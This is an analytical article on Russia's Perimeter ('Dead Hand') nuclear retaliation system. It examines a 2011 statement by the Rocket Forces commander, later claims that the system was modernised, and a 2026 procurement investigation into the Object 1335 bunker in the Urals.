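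The rest of Nosovsky's article gives little reason to trust its wording. He writes that missiles will be launched "unless there is no signal" from the command centre to cancel the attack, which literally means that they launch only if someone cancels it. He describes Perimeter as a form of artificial intelligence, while admitting that all the available information comes with words like "probably" and "possibly". He then uses the quotation to show that the doomsday machine is no myth, so wording in which the machine gives orders helped his argument.

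Adevărul is not a careful source either, and it wrongly calls Colonel Yarynich a general. But it quotes Karakayev only to show that Perimeter still exists, so it had less reason to alter what he said about the order. It says the missiles are at the disposal of the "command" of the Perimeter system, which could suggest a headquarters with people in it. More likely, the translator had trouble with the term "command missiles".

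Neither version includes the interviewer's question. The opening "yes" in the English version and "exists today as well" in the Romanian one suggest that the interviewer asked only whether Russia still had the system. That would explain why Karakayev said so little about how Perimeter works. Adevărul's quotation also ends in an ellipsis, so he may have said more.

Military Review's *Russian "Perimeter". Dead hand on live button*, a translated Russian article, first credits a British tabloid with the news that Karakayev had confirmed that the system existed, then traces the confirmation to the December 2011 interview in Komsomolskaya Pravda.

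### A route for the order, or its author?

In Adevărul's version, the launch order already exists and the problem is how to deliver it. Karakayev's sentence therefore describes what happens after the fourth decision point, at which a person or a machine issues the order. In Pravda.Ru's version, the sentence describes the fourth point itself, and the machine makes the decision. If that version were accurate, a serving commander would have admitted that Perimeter could work in an automatic mode, which Soviet planners had rejected according to Yarynich and two of the Pentagon's witnesses.

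The phrase "come from" is easy to misread because it can refer to the device that transmits a message, such as a telephone, or to the person speaking into it. An order from a command missile passes through the missile's transmitter whether an officer or a computer composed it, but the words "not people" rule out an officer.

Karakayev's condition is also narrower than the one in most accounts of Perimeter. He mentions only launchers that the order cannot reach, not dead leaders or a destroyed General Staff. If a president survived an attack and ordered retaliation, but the lines to two missile divisions were down, a command missile could take his order to them. This use of the system needs no delegation of authority, and it fits Podvig's description of Perimeter as one communication system among many.

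Karakayev's answer does not establish that this is Perimeter's only use. He may have chosen the simplest example, or the one least likely to alarm readers. His answer is compatible with a reserve command post that issues the order after the leadership has died, and even with one that does so automatically.

### What combat duty means

Karakayev confirmed that Perimeter exists, that it is on combat duty and that its missiles can deliver a launch order. "Combat duty" is easy to misread, especially in English, where "on alert" can suggest that someone has switched the system on for a crisis.

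Combat duty is the normal peacetime state of a Russian missile regiment. Its crews work in shifts and keep the equipment ready to carry out an order. The leadership would still have to send the preliminary command before a launch order could take effect. Perimeter could therefore be on combat duty for years without anyone authorizing a reserve command post to act. General Korobushin made a similar distinction in 1992, when he said that the system was in place but not on.

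Karakayev's answer contradicts the claim that Russia switched Perimeter off for good in 1995. He spoke only about the present, so his answer doesn't show that the system had stayed on duty continuously.

Karakayev also did not say which parts of the system were on duty. The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen, Object 1335, probably was not, at least as a working command post. The military unit there began standing duty in April 2011 to keep the installed equipment working and went on combat duty only in 2017, according to its own chronology. Karakayev must therefore have meant the command missiles, perhaps with other command posts. The view that the bunker is the central part of Perimeter is hard to reconcile with the system being on combat duty six years before the bunker was.

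The missiles at Yurya are the obvious candidates. START I classed them as "non-deployed", but that label only determined how they counted under the treaty, so they could still have been on combat duty with a crew ready to launch them.

Karakayev indirectly supported this identification on another occasion, when he said that the Rocket Forces had no plans to reduce the number of their missile armies or divisions. They had three armies and twelve divisions at the time, but only eleven of the divisions had combat missiles. The twelfth, at Yurya, had Sirena, the command version of the Topol, so he was counting a division whose only evident purpose was to send orders.

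### What he left out

In his answer, Karakayev does not mention sensors or any permission from the leadership, such as a preliminary command. He also does not say whether officers at a reserve post would have to agree before the command missiles took off. In Adevărul's version, he does not call the system "automated" or "automatic".

These omissions are not evidence either way, because an officer asked whether a secret system exists has no reason to describe its operating rules, which are probably more secret than its existence. Silence about the crew may have been useful too, because it gave foreign planners no reason to hope that Russian officers would refuse to launch. The silence also did nothing to reassure readers who feared an accidental launch.

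### How much weight can one answer bear?

Karakayev's answer is an official disclosure because he gave it as the commander in charge. He had joined the missile force in 1983, two years before Perimeter entered service, and had led a missile division and a missile army before taking command of the whole force in 2010. He was responsible for the launchers that would receive Perimeter's signal. Korobushin and Yarynich also knew the system at first hand, but they described it after the Soviet Union had collapsed and could not speak for the Russian state.

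Karakayev is most authoritative on the hardware, because his service operated the missiles. The rules for issuing an order without the leadership would have come from his superiors. In 2004, for example, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff approved Object 1335 as the basis of the General Staff's own reserve channel. Karakayev surely knew a good deal about such arrangements, but he had no authority to change them or explain them to a newspaper.

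Karakayev was also not a neutral witness, and some of his other public statements that month need careful reading. The Rocket Forces had planned ten missile launches for 2011 but carried out three. In his report on the year, he also counted a launch from December 2010, on the grounds that it fell within the "2011 academic year". He then announced eleven launches for 2012. *Russia to test 11 intercontinental ballistic missiles in 2013* (2012) reports that the service carried out five, and that he then promised eleven for 2013.

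The commander presented his launch figures favorably, so he might also exaggerate how well a backup system works. He is less likely to have invented the system, because the treaty declarations, the continued activity at Yurya and the designers' histories all independently support its existence. He made no claim about what happens inside a reserve command post, and there is no comparable evidence to support or contradict one.

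### The other announcements that month

The Rocket Forces celebrate their founding on 17 December, and their commander usually talks to the press in the days before. RIA Novosti's *U.S. conducts 12 START inspections in Russia in 2011* (2011) reports that on 16 December 2011 Karakayev discussed the New START treaty, which had entered into force that February, at the service's headquarters in Vlasikha. American teams had carried out 12 inspections of his installations. The remark about Perimeter thus came at a time of year when the commander routinely answers questions about his service, not at an event arranged to reveal it.

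That month he also announced a new "fourth-generation" command system, which would go to command posts and to fixed and mobile missile units in 2012, according to Brahmand's *Russia's SMF to receive 4G control systems*. He said command links had become more important because the launch systems were ageing.

This was the ordinary system for sending orders to the missile force, and the announcement is not evidence that Russia was upgrading Perimeter. Despite the numbering, each "generation" seems to have been only a moderate upgrade of the one before. The Rocket Forces had reported completing the "third generation" only in 2008, and in January 2014 the Ministry of Defence was already planning further work from 2016, according to TASS.

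The ordinary system helps explain what Karakayev meant by launchers that an order could not reach. An earlier commander, Nikolai Solovtsov, had described its third generation as having spare relay, radio and satellite channels that could carry a launch order directly to individual silos. A launcher would need a command missile only if all of its channels failed.

### The dispute over missile defence

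Russia was quarrelling with NATO at the time over American missile defences in Europe. In late November 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered a new early-warning radar near Kaliningrad to go on duty at once. According to Military Review's *Preventive "strike" on Western missile defense systems*, he attended the ceremony a week later and called the radar a signal to NATO.

In TASS's *No MD able to intercept RF IBM units* (2011), Colonel General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the Rocket Forces' main staff who was advising Karakayev, said that no missile defence could intercept Russian warheads. TASS later reported that Karakayev had made the same claim about the Topol-M and the RS-24, then Russia's newest missiles.

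Missile defence is most useful to a country that strikes first, because its interceptors then face only the missiles that have survived and received an order to launch. If the attack cuts off half the surviving launchers from command, the defence has half as many missiles to stop. Perimeter can't help a warhead get past an interceptor, but by getting the order to those launchers, it would make the retaliation larger and the defence less effective.

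Karakayev's answer therefore suited the government's message that nobody could disarm Russia. There is no evidence that he mentioned Perimeter for this reason, and the interviewer's question is enough to explain why he did. But the dispute gave him a good reason to answer a question that a Soviet commander surely would have declined.

### Has anyone repeated or corrected it?

Neither Karakayev nor the Ministry of Defence seems to have withdrawn or qualified the 2011 answer, and neither is known to have repeated it in comparable detail. The ministry apparently did not correct the Pravda.Ru wording either, but its silence does not mean it approves every version in circulation. Governments rarely correct translations on foreign-language websites, and this one made Russian retaliation sound more certain.

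Karakayev has since spoken about command and control in more general terms. TASS's *Russian Strategic Missile Forces fully ready to perform missions* quotes him telling the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda, after his promotion to colonel general, that the control system for troops and weapons "consistently demonstrates its reliability". He could be including Perimeter, but he could equally be referring only to the ordinary command system.

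The better-known later remarks come from people outside the chain of command. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* reports that Yesin, who had retired from the Rocket Forces long before he advised Karakayev, said in 2018 that Russia had modernised Perimeter. Medvedev, by then deputy chairman of the Security Council, invoked the Dead Hand in a warning to Russia's adversaries on 31 July 2025.

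## What have Russian officials and generals said about modernisation since 2018?

Since 2018, Russian officials and officers have described a new command missile, a better protected command post and new automation equipment. Only retired major general Viktor Khalin has written that Perimeter can now retaliate automatically. No serving official is known to have repeated his claim.

Someone who says that Russia has modernised Perimeter could truthfully mean any of three things. New missiles and radio links change how a launch order travels. A stronger bunker gives the people and equipment at a reserve command post a better chance of surviving. A change in who decides is different, because a launch order might then no longer need a human act.

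| Speaker and date | Post | What had changed or would change | Who decides to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor Yesin, November 2018 | Retired chief of the Rocket Forces' main staff | Perimeter, in some unspecified way | Nothing reported |
| Alexei Krivoruchko, December 2019 | Deputy minister of defence | The command missile | Nothing reported |
| Vladimir Putin, November 2020 | President | A protected command post | Nothing reported |
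| Sergei Karakayev, December 2021 | Commander of the Rocket Forces | Missiles in the Kirov region | Nothing reported |
| Viktor Khalin, 2022 | Retired major general | Automation equipment at Object 1335 | Unclear |
| Yu. Andreev, 2025 | Colonel | The duty status of Object 1335 | Nothing reported |
| Viktor Khalin, 2026 | Retired major general | The capabilities of Object 1335 | An automatic strike is technically possible |

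### Yesin: improved, but not enough

Yesin, a colonel general, led the main staff of the Rocket Forces from 1994 to 1996. In November 2018 he gave an interview to the weekly Zvezda, and the news agency Interfax-AVN announced in its headline about the interview that Russia had modernised Perimeter. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates his own, more modest words as "The 'Perimeter' system is functioning, and it is even improved."

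He did not say what had improved. He may have meant changes at Object 1335. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, found that the site received a new part of the system in the 2000s. The unit there also went on combat duty in 2017, according to its own chronology. Either would justify the word "improved". He probably did not mean the new command missile, which seems to have reached its regiment in 2022, or the large building programme at Object 1335, which only began in 2018.

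The interviewer then asked whether Perimeter could guarantee retaliation if an enemy struck first. Yesin answered that by the time the system was working, Russia would have few means left, and that "we can launch only the missiles which survive after the aggressor's first strike". This is true of any retaliation that waits until after an enemy's strike has landed, and Soviet planners had accepted it. Yesin presented it as a serious weakness because he was arguing for a different policy. The United States was preparing to leave the treaty that banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Yesin said that if it put such missiles in Europe, Russia would have to abandon its doctrine of retaliation and plan to strike first. He added that Russia still had no effective response to these missiles.

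Yesin's argument counts against Valery Yarynich's case that Perimeter makes leaders less hasty. Yesin was considering a threat much like the Pershing II missiles of the 1980s. He said that Perimeter worked but still concluded that Russia should not wait. He was retired and did not set policy. The military commentator Viktor Murakhovsky thought his proposal premature because the United States was a long way from deploying such missiles. But Yesin was one of the few former senior Rocket Forces commanders who spoke about Perimeter in public.

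He also had a reason to understate what Perimeter could do, because a reliable second strike would have weakened his case for a first one. His statement that the system worked is therefore somewhat more credible. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* points out that he did not describe how anyone would activate the system, or mention sensors or equipment for monitoring communications. The word "automated" in the news report comes from the agency's own background paragraphs.

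### Sirena-M and the new links

Alexei Krivoruchko, the deputy defence minister responsible for armaments, reportedly named a new mobile command missile, Sirena-M, in December 2019. It was to replace Sirena, which carried its transmitter on a Topol missile. The reported statement covers hardware and does not reveal who may order a launch.

Two years later Karakayev announced what was probably the same missile without naming it. Novichkov reports in *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces receive new ICBMs* that Karakayev told the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda on 17 December that four regiments would go on duty in 2022. One of them, in the Kirov region, would have "mobile Yars launchers". The 76th regiment, which has command missiles, is at Yurya in that region. Sirena-M is based on the Yars, so Karakayev's description was accurate but incomplete, and a reader would have assumed that the missiles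 carried warheads.

The Ministry of Defence was equally discreet. In 2022 a newspaper for Rocket Forces veterans, available on rvsn.info (2022), printed a ministry notice that put the number of divisions with mobile missiles at eight. Six had finished switching to the Yars and the division at Bologoye was about to start. The notice did not name the eighth, but it was very probably Yurya, because the Rocket Forces had twelve divisions and four of them used silos.

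Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) concluded from a satellite image taken that August that the 76th regiment appeared to have received Sirena-M. Khodorkovsky's delivery date of 2025 may therefore refer to the end of the programme rather than the first missiles.

Replacing the Topol is weak evidence that Russia has changed its thinking about retaliation. The Topol was a Soviet missile that most of the mobile force had already stopped using. Keeping it for a single regiment would have required separate spare parts and training for nine launchers. Russia would have had to replace it even if it wanted Perimeter to work exactly as before.

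The ministry also announced improvements to ordinary communications. Another notice in the veterans' newspaper reported that over the previous four years the Rocket Forces had received new digital transmission systems and had been renewing their satellite stations and radios, and that command posts down to division level now had digital equipment. The ministry claimed that information and orders now passed through the chain of command faster and that the officers in charge made better decisions. It did not mention Perimeter, but LB.ua reports that Khalin said Perimeter had gained mobile command posts and communication channels through space.

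Extra channels could make a reserve post less likely to act by mistake, because a broken cable or failed relay would be less likely to be mistaken for the destruction of the government. That benefit disappears if a single attack or accident can disable all the channels at once. None of these speakers gave this as a reason for the upgrade.

The same newspaper carried a ministry description of the Rocket Forces as ready to carry out their tasks "by order of the President". This is one of the few official statements from these years about whose order is needed, but it is a standard formula and does not address the situation Perimeter was built for. A president who had authorised a reserve post to launch after his death would, in a sense, have given the order in advance.

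### Putin's protected command post

On 11 November 2020, Vladimir Putin told senior officers and defence industry officials that Russia had almost finished a new command post. He called it an "absolutely secure facility for controlling strategic nuclear forces, among others" (The Moscow Times, *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post*, 2020). He said its safety margin would be exceptionally high and that control systems had to keep working even after a nuclear strike. He also told the officials to keep upgrading these systems, however modern they already were.

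Putin announced a bunker, but in the remarks that The Moscow Times quotes, he did not name the site or mention Perimeter. The newspaper brought up Perimeter in its last paragraph, describing it as a system that would launch missiles automatically. It linked to Nicholas Thompson's article in Wired, but that article reports that people in a bunker would decide whether to launch. A hurried reader could wrongly conclude that Putin had announced an automatic launch system.

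He was probably talking about Object 1335. Inshe TV, a Ukrainian outlet, calls his remark the first official hint about the site, and in its version of his words the command post is "absolutely protected". That wording resembles a chronology that Podvig published from a poster about the site's military unit, in which the first proposals, made between 1975 and 1980, were for a command post with "absolute" protection. The timing also fits, because construction was heaviest in 2020 and 2021, according to the procurement records.

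It is still not certain that Putin meant Object 1335. He spoke of "creation", but construction of Object 1335 began in 1982, and its unit had been on combat duty for three years by the time he spoke. He might have meant new parts of the old complex, or a different bunker. He was also repeating what his subordinates had told him ("I was told"), and officials tend to tell a president that projects are nearly finished.

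If he did mean Object 1335, his statement is the most authoritative of this period, but only on protection. He did not say who would work in the post, what they could order, or whether they could act without him. A bunker that can survive a direct hit is useful whether officers or a computer would issue the order.

### Trial duty in 2022, combat duty in 2023

According to LB.ua, Khalin helped develop the original Perimeter and worked on its modernisation from 2005 to 2010, so unlike Yarynich he knew about equipment from after the 1980s. But his work seems to have ended eight years before the main building programme started, so his 2022 and 2026 accounts may rely partly on what former colleagues told him.

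According to a summary by The Insider, an independent Russian news site, Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on trial combat duty. New Russian military equipment often goes through this stage, in which crews use it under real conditions before the armed forces fully accept it. In Russian military usage, "automation" normally covers the computers, displays and data links that officers at a command post work with, so the word need not mean a change in who decides. Khalin's statement is therefore compatible with Perimeter working exactly as Podvig describes it.

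According to The Insider, Colonel Andreev said in 2025 that Object 1335 had gone on combat duty in 2023 after many years of trial operation. The Insider does not state his job, whether he was still serving or how he knew this, so his account is hard to assess, though it follows naturally from Khalin's.

Andreev's date conflicts with the one in the unit's own chronology. The simplest explanation is that the unit began full duty with the older equipment in 2017 and the new automation system finished its trials in 2023. The phrase "many years of trial operation" is harder to reconcile with Khalin's 2022 statement that trial combat duty was still in preparation. But both men could be right, because engineers can operate a system on trial for years before it takes on any combat role.

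Accounts of Andreev's claim also differ over the word "again". LB.ua, citing Russian military publications, writes that the system was put on combat readiness "again" in 2023. The word implies that Perimeter had been out of service and supports the story that it was revived. The Insider's summary of Andreev does not include "again", and its description of a facility entering combat duty after long trials sounds like a new installation being accepted. Podvig told The Insider that nobody had deactivated anything.

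### Khalin's two modes

Khalin's most quoted statement is that the system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". The Dossier Center quoted it from Khalin's published text in September 2026, and Podvig then quoted the Dossier Center. Podvig gives the Russian words as well as his English translation, so the contrast between "automated" and "automatic" is not a translator's mistake, but he does not give the title or date of Khalin's text. The Insider attributes a very similar statement to Khalin in 2026, that Object 1335 has the "technical possibility" of an automatic retaliatory strike. Both statements may well come from the same article.

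Podvig directly quotes only the words about the two modes and paraphrases the statement that the system can work this way after the upgrade. It is therefore unclear whether Khalin presented automatic mode as new or listed it among the system's features. If the upgrade added automatic mode, Khalin's account would fit those of Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich, who said that the Soviet command had rejected automatic retaliation. If the original system already had it, Korobushin and Katayev would look more reliable than they have so far.

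If The Insider quotes him correctly, Khalin wrote about an automatic retaliatory strike, so he meant more than the automatic relay of orders. The phrase about the two modes, taken alone, could be harmless. Russian engineers use this pair of words for all sorts of equipment, including radio stations that can pass on messages with or without an operator. An "automatic mode" at Object 1335 might therefore mean only that orders from Moscow go straight through to the command missiles.

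Even so, a "technical possibility" describes only what the equipment can do. It does not mean that the General Staff has approved the automatic mode, that crews train with it, or that anyone intends to switch it on. In strict military usage, the Russian term for a retaliatory strike means one launched after absorbing an attack. If Khalin used the term strictly, the system would fire only after nuclear explosions. His claim also concerns only one of Russia's reserve command posts.

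Podvig, who dates the capability for automatic launch to the 1980s, sees no sign that the basic principles of Russian command and control have changed. The Insider quotes an earlier, more categorical comment in which he said that Perimeter "did not have and does not have" an automatic response. The two positions are compatible if the system can launch automatically but the armed forces have never used it that way, though most readers would have taken his earlier wording to mean that it lacked the capability.

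Khalin is a better witness than Podvig on the equipment because he helped build it. Podvig's caution about whether Russian practice has changed is reasonable, but he has no access to the current rules, and outsiders might not be able to detect a change in them. Khalin, as these accounts quote him, makes no claim about the rules.

Khalin may also have had reasons to make the system sound formidable. He was writing about his own work, and readers of Russian military publications would presumably have liked to read that retaliation was certain. He is less likely to have intended a threat to the West, because a retired general's article in a specialist publication is a poor way to deliver one. Khalin's 2022 statement seems to have attracted little attention abroad until the investigators publicised it four years later.

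The Insider lists the articles by Khalin and Andreev, along with the scale of the construction, among the investigators' reasons for concluding that the Dead Hand had returned. When Tsygankova reported the modernisation in Rodina, she credited the investigation to the Danish outlet Danwatch, though some of the evidence had come from these two Russian officers.

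## Do documents and satellite images support the modernisation claims?

Purchasing records and satellite images support the claim that Russia has modernised Object 1335, the bunker inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen. Builders enlarged and re-equipped it on a very large scale between 2018 and at least 2024. The records and images do not support the more dramatic claim that Russia has "reactivated" Perimeter, and they show almost nothing about who would decide to launch.

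Most of this evidence comes from an investigation that Danwatch published on 26 September 2026 with the British newspaper The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center.

### How the reporters found the orders

Over many months in 2024, Danwatch downloaded more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database. The Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, but the journalists got round this with scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The documents go back to 2011, cover many sites and include hundreds of original floor plans of Rocket Forces bases. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) gives a total of around 2.5 million, which includes other public records.

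The reporters used the object number to link orders to the mountain. *Rusia ar moderniza un buncăr nuclear secret din Urali* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian summary of the investigation, reports that the defence ministry's 8th Main Directorate for Military Construction placed thousands of orders for Object 1335. According to one tender, the site would house equipment for command, communications and security systems, and rooms for personnel on permanent standby.

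Many of the goods were ordinary, such as toilets, taps and reflective vests. Others suit a bunker that has to keep working during a nuclear war: mine ventilation, filters against radioactive particles and chemical and biological agents, and electrical equipment designed to survive explosions and earthquakes. Contractors whose work involved state secrets needed a licence from the FSB, the Russian security service. Delivery drivers could not carry phones or computers.

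None of the tenders the reporters quote mentions Perimeter. The reporters linked the site to Perimeter through the articles by Viktor Khalin and Colonel Andreev, so they identified the site much more firmly than the system inside it. The purchases don't show which system is there, because any large underground structure needs pipes and insulation. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, lists Danish insulation and Swiss valves among the purchases, some of them made after the European Union began restricting military and dual-use exports to Russia in 2014.

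The reporters also interviewed former soldiers of military unit 20003, which operates the site. One said the tunnels are so extensive that buses run through them. Danwatch found hundreds of photographs of the unit's base on the surface but only one that seems to come from inside the mountain. Novosti's *PLANINA SUDNJEG DANA*, a Serbian report, describes a picture of a person in a huge tunnel with tyre tracks on the floor, which is consistent with the soldier's story.

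### How much the ministry bought

| Item | Danwatch, 2018 to 2024 | The Sunday Times |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 22,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes |
| Electric cable | About 600 km | 361.4 km in 2020 alone |
| Lighting | 14,000 lamps and bulbs | 5,429 light fittings in 2020 alone |
| Ventilation units | 182 | 160 in 2020 alone |
| Power supply | 21 substations | 30 transformers in 2020 alone |

The Danwatch figures here come from reports by Dima and LB.ua, and the Sunday Times figures from a report by The Insider. Most of the differences between them arise because they cover different periods. Work peaked in 2020 and 2021, and in 2020 alone the ministry bought about 60 per cent of the cable and nearly 90 per cent of the ventilation units. Novosti, citing the New York Post, gives 160 ventilation units for the whole programme, but this is probably the figure for 2020 alone. The two steel totals still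 differ, perhaps because Danwatch counted metal parts as well as reinforcing bars.

The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers. LB.ua reports that the chambers appear in papers about a compressed-air system, so there may be others that the system did not reach. The main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart in a straight line.

The ministry also bought about 56,500 tonnes of cement. Engineering professor Per Goltermann of the Technical University of Denmark estimated how much concrete this would make. Dima reports his estimate as 150,000 cubic metres, and The Insider as 150,000 square metres. Dima's unit must be right, because it implies about 377 kilograms of cement per cubic metre, which is normal for structural concrete. The mistake matters because a reader could take The Insider's figure for the floor area of a bunker the size of twenty football pitches.

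Actualno also reports 13,000 tonnes of sand. Concrete usually contains more sand than cement by weight, so this is far too little for the reported amount of cement. Either the builders got most of their sand elsewhere, perhaps by crushing rock from the tunnels, or the documents are incomplete.

The investigators put the cost at hundreds of millions of pounds, or tens of billions of roubles at 2026 exchange rates, but Inshe TV printed the figure under a heading about "trillions of roubles".

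Some of the cement, lamps and taps the ministry ordered may have gone into the flats and barracks of a nearby military town rather than the bunker. Charter97, a Belarusian news site that summarised the Dossier Center's findings, reports that the town stood beside the mountain by 2020. It was being built while purchases for the bunker were rising, so the totals are a rough guide to the bunker's size.

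In 2019 the ministry bought cooling equipment with a total capacity of about five megawatts. The journalists suggest that it cools communications, computing and electrical equipment that runs continuously, which is plausible because a sealed bunker traps heat. But a radio station with powerful transmitters would also need cooling, so the purchase is not evidence of software that makes decisions.

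### Satellite images

An order proves only that an official asked for something. In a programme of this size, goods can go missing, arrive late or go to another site. The satellite images provide an independent check. They show large heaps of excavated rock, a new road and earthworks near the entrances, so workers were digging into the mountain while the ministry was buying drilling equipment.

Libertatea's *Ce este „Obiectul 1335”, buncărul secret din Urali* reports six new entrances, and Novosti reports that new entrances were built between 2022 and 2025. Work therefore continued after purchases peaked and after the year in which Danwatch collected its documents. Andreev says Object 1335 went on combat duty in 2023. If both dates are right, construction was still under way at the site when it did.

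More entrances would make the bunker harder to disable, because an attacker would have to block all of them to trap the people inside. Some may also have been temporary openings for removing rock. The images don't show the equipment inside, so they can't establish whether the chambers contained workspace for officers or an automatic trigger.

### Fifty years of building

The best evidence about the site's past is a poster with a history of military unit 20003. The Dossier Center found a photograph of it, and Podvig published the Russian text with a machine translation. Between 1975 and 1980, when the first proposals were made, engineers showed that antennas buried deep underground could work, and a design bureau for heavy machinery started looking for a suitable place.

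On 11 February 1981 the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production, adopted decision No. 48. Under it, designers drew up technical proposals for "Grot" as a backup central command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Surveyors measured how well the rock conducted electricity and confirmed that it was "radio transparent", meaning that radio waves of certain frequencies could pass through it. The antennas could therefore stay inside the mountain instead of on the surface, where a nuclear explosion would probably destroy them.

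Construction began under decision No. 27 of 25 January 1982. According to the poster, work continues "to the present day" under presidential decrees, government resolutions and decisions of the defence minister.

Dima's claim that Perimeter was active in the new mountain complex in 1985 is very unlikely to be true. Builders had started only three years earlier, and the unit did not begin standing duty until 2011. The silo-based command missiles entered service in January 1985, so someone who treats the missiles and the bunker as one system could easily give both the same date.

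The next important decisions came two decades later, starting with the 2004 approval of the site for the General Staff's reserve channel. Charter97 reports that Khalin said Vladimir Putin signed a secret decree in May 2005 on a new control element for Perimeter, and that by 2010 engineers had tested it and sent it to the mountain. This agrees well with the poster, because the unit's first duty in 2011 was to look after equipment already there. The unit began full combat duty in 2017, a year before the large purchases.

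Khalin's new control element therefore reached the mountain about eight years before the building programme that Danwatch uncovered, and before the earliest procurement files in the collection. Cement orders from 2018 onwards show what Russia later built around the equipment, but they would not reveal whether Russia changed how Perimeter works between 2005 and 2010.

The unit presumably made the poster for its own members and visitors, so it was probably not meant to mislead foreigners. But a unit celebrating its history is unlikely to dwell on years when the money ran out. Actualno reports that the investigators think the site may have been inactive after the end of the Cold War. A long pause in building during the 1990s would help to explain why it took 29 years from the start of construction to the first duty shift. It would not mean that a working launch system had been switched off,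 since the bunker was still unfinished.

### Lewis and Podvig

Jeffrey Lewis, who teaches arms control at Stanford University, examined Danwatch's documents before publication. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, which reproduces much of Danwatch's article in Romanian, quotes him as saying the simplest explanation is that Russia is probably putting the Dead Hand (Perimeter) back into operation. He called this a bold claim but said things are sometimes exactly what they seem.

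Lewis based his argument on the site's reputation as the command centre of the Rocket Forces and the headquarters of the Dead Hand. He reasoned that if Russia had renovated the site on a massive scale and brought it back into service, it would probably use it for its original purpose. He thought that other signals from Russia supported this conclusion and that Moscow was worried about American capabilities. He also consulted people inside and outside Russia, who he says confirmed his suspicion. He doesn't name them, so readers cannot judge how much they knew.

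Andy Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under Barack Obama, agreed. He told Danwatch that he had no reason to think it was anything else, and that Putin was very paranoid about attacks on the leadership. Weber's argument is about motive, and he does not appear to have added any evidence about the equipment.

Podvig accepts that Russia has built what the investigators found. He objects to the word "reactivated" because he sees no sign that Perimeter was ever deactivated. He thinks the recent work probably gave the site new capabilities but did not change its function. He also rejects Weber's explanation, arguing that a country with nuclear weapons needs a command system that can survive an attack, so building one is not evidence of paranoia.

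Russia would have needed the steel and cement whether it was reviving an abandoned bunker or improving one already in use, so they do not settle this disagreement. The unit's history supports Podvig. The site had been on duty since 2011, and nothing in its known history shows that Russia shut down a working command post there. Other reserve posts existed before this one was ready, and Sergei Karakayev confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty. To show that the system was revived, Lewis and Danwatch would need to say when it stopped operating, and neither does.

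Danwatch writes that military analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant, but it also reports that Western intelligence services had watched the mountain since the Cold War. Weber called the complex a "very, very high priority" for them. Intelligence services do watch disused sites in case work resumes, but outside analysts may have believed this one was dormant because they could not see what was happening there.

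The records support Podvig less strongly on whether the system's function has changed. He is right that they contain no sign of a change, but construction orders probably wouldn't show one, so the question remains open. A new rule for the duty crew requires no construction, and a ministry would not advertise new launch software in a public tender. Charter97 and Novosti both report that the documents contain no proof of fully automatic operation, and according to TSN, a Ukrainian outlet, the investigation does not claim that the system constantly makes its own decisions.

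Lewis and Podvig also disagree less than the headlines suggest. In the Dossier Center's story, as Charter97 retells it, Lewis said that the Kremlin sees the site as a stabilising element that gives Russia's leaders more confidence and time. He thought of them as insecure rather than as cartoon villains, and believed they feared that the United States might do to Putin what it had done to Iran's leader. Podvig could accept the point about time without accepting that Perimeter had ever been switched off. According to Podvig, whom the Dossier Center also quoted, the Center itself avoided saying that the system had been reactivated.

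Neither the US bombing of Iran nor the fate of Iran's leader can explain Russia's original decision to do the work, which began in 2018. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, told Danwatch that Russia had to dig deeper and reinforce the mountain because the United States had used bunker-busting bombs on deeply buried sites in Iran. Those attacks came years after the work began, and after it had peaked. They may be a reason to continue it, and such bombs were already a threat in 2018.

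### Reactions in Russia

Russian state media reported the investigation as news. Есина's article in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, published the next day, relied on the foreign reporters and included no comment from the Russian defence ministry.

The newspaper changed the emphasis. In Digi24's version, Lewis says that Russia is probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation, while in Есина's he says that it is apparently undergoing large-scale modernisation. Есина's wording removes any suggestion that the system had been out of service, and the article adds that Perimeter has been on duty since 1985. It also presents a decision by artificial intelligence as fact, although nothing in the procurement documents supports this.

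The article ends with a quotation from a developer called "Vladimir Yarynin", who says he knows of no reliable way to disable Perimeter. The name looks like a garbled version of Valery Yarynich, who died in 2012. A reader could easily take the quotation for a new comment by a Russian insider on the modernised system.

On 28 September, two commentators spoke about Perimeter on the state news outlet Vesti. One, Kazakov, said that it had never been switched off. The other, Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok, said in an interview that Тюлюбаева wrote up that Russia's likely adversary was always working on ways to paralyse the country's leadership and escape retaliation, but that "this will never happen". He said that Perimeter would ensure the enemy suffered unacceptable damage whatever it did.

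Kazakov's statement agrees with Podvig's, but Vesti does not explain how Kazakov could know. Khodarenok spoke about deterrence in general. In the published interview, he does not discuss Object 1335, the purchases or what had changed, so he neither confirms nor disputes the investigation.

Libertatea reports that Russia's presidential administration did not answer the journalists' questions, and no official reply was known by early October 2026. The silence is hard to interpret because a government that keeps such sites secret would probably refuse to comment whether or not the report was accurate.

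### Were the open tenders a signal?

According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, experts believe that Russia's defence ministry deliberately published its tenders so that foreign governments would learn of the work. Inshe TV attributes the same view, about both the tenders and the traces visible from space, to "many military analysts". Neither outlet names these experts or analysts.

The idea has some logic, because a protected bunker, like Perimeter itself, deters only an enemy who knows about it. Putin spoke publicly about a new protected command post in 2020, when purchases were at their height. The ministry also kept ordering goods for Object 1335 under that name for years, although it could have hidden the destination.

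The way the records came to light suggests that the tenders were not meant as a message to the West. The Russian authorities tried to restrict access to the database, and the orders were among more than two million documents. The Western public learned of the tenders only after about eight years. Western intelligence services hardly needed such a message, because they already watched the mountain and could see the heaps of rock on their own satellite images.

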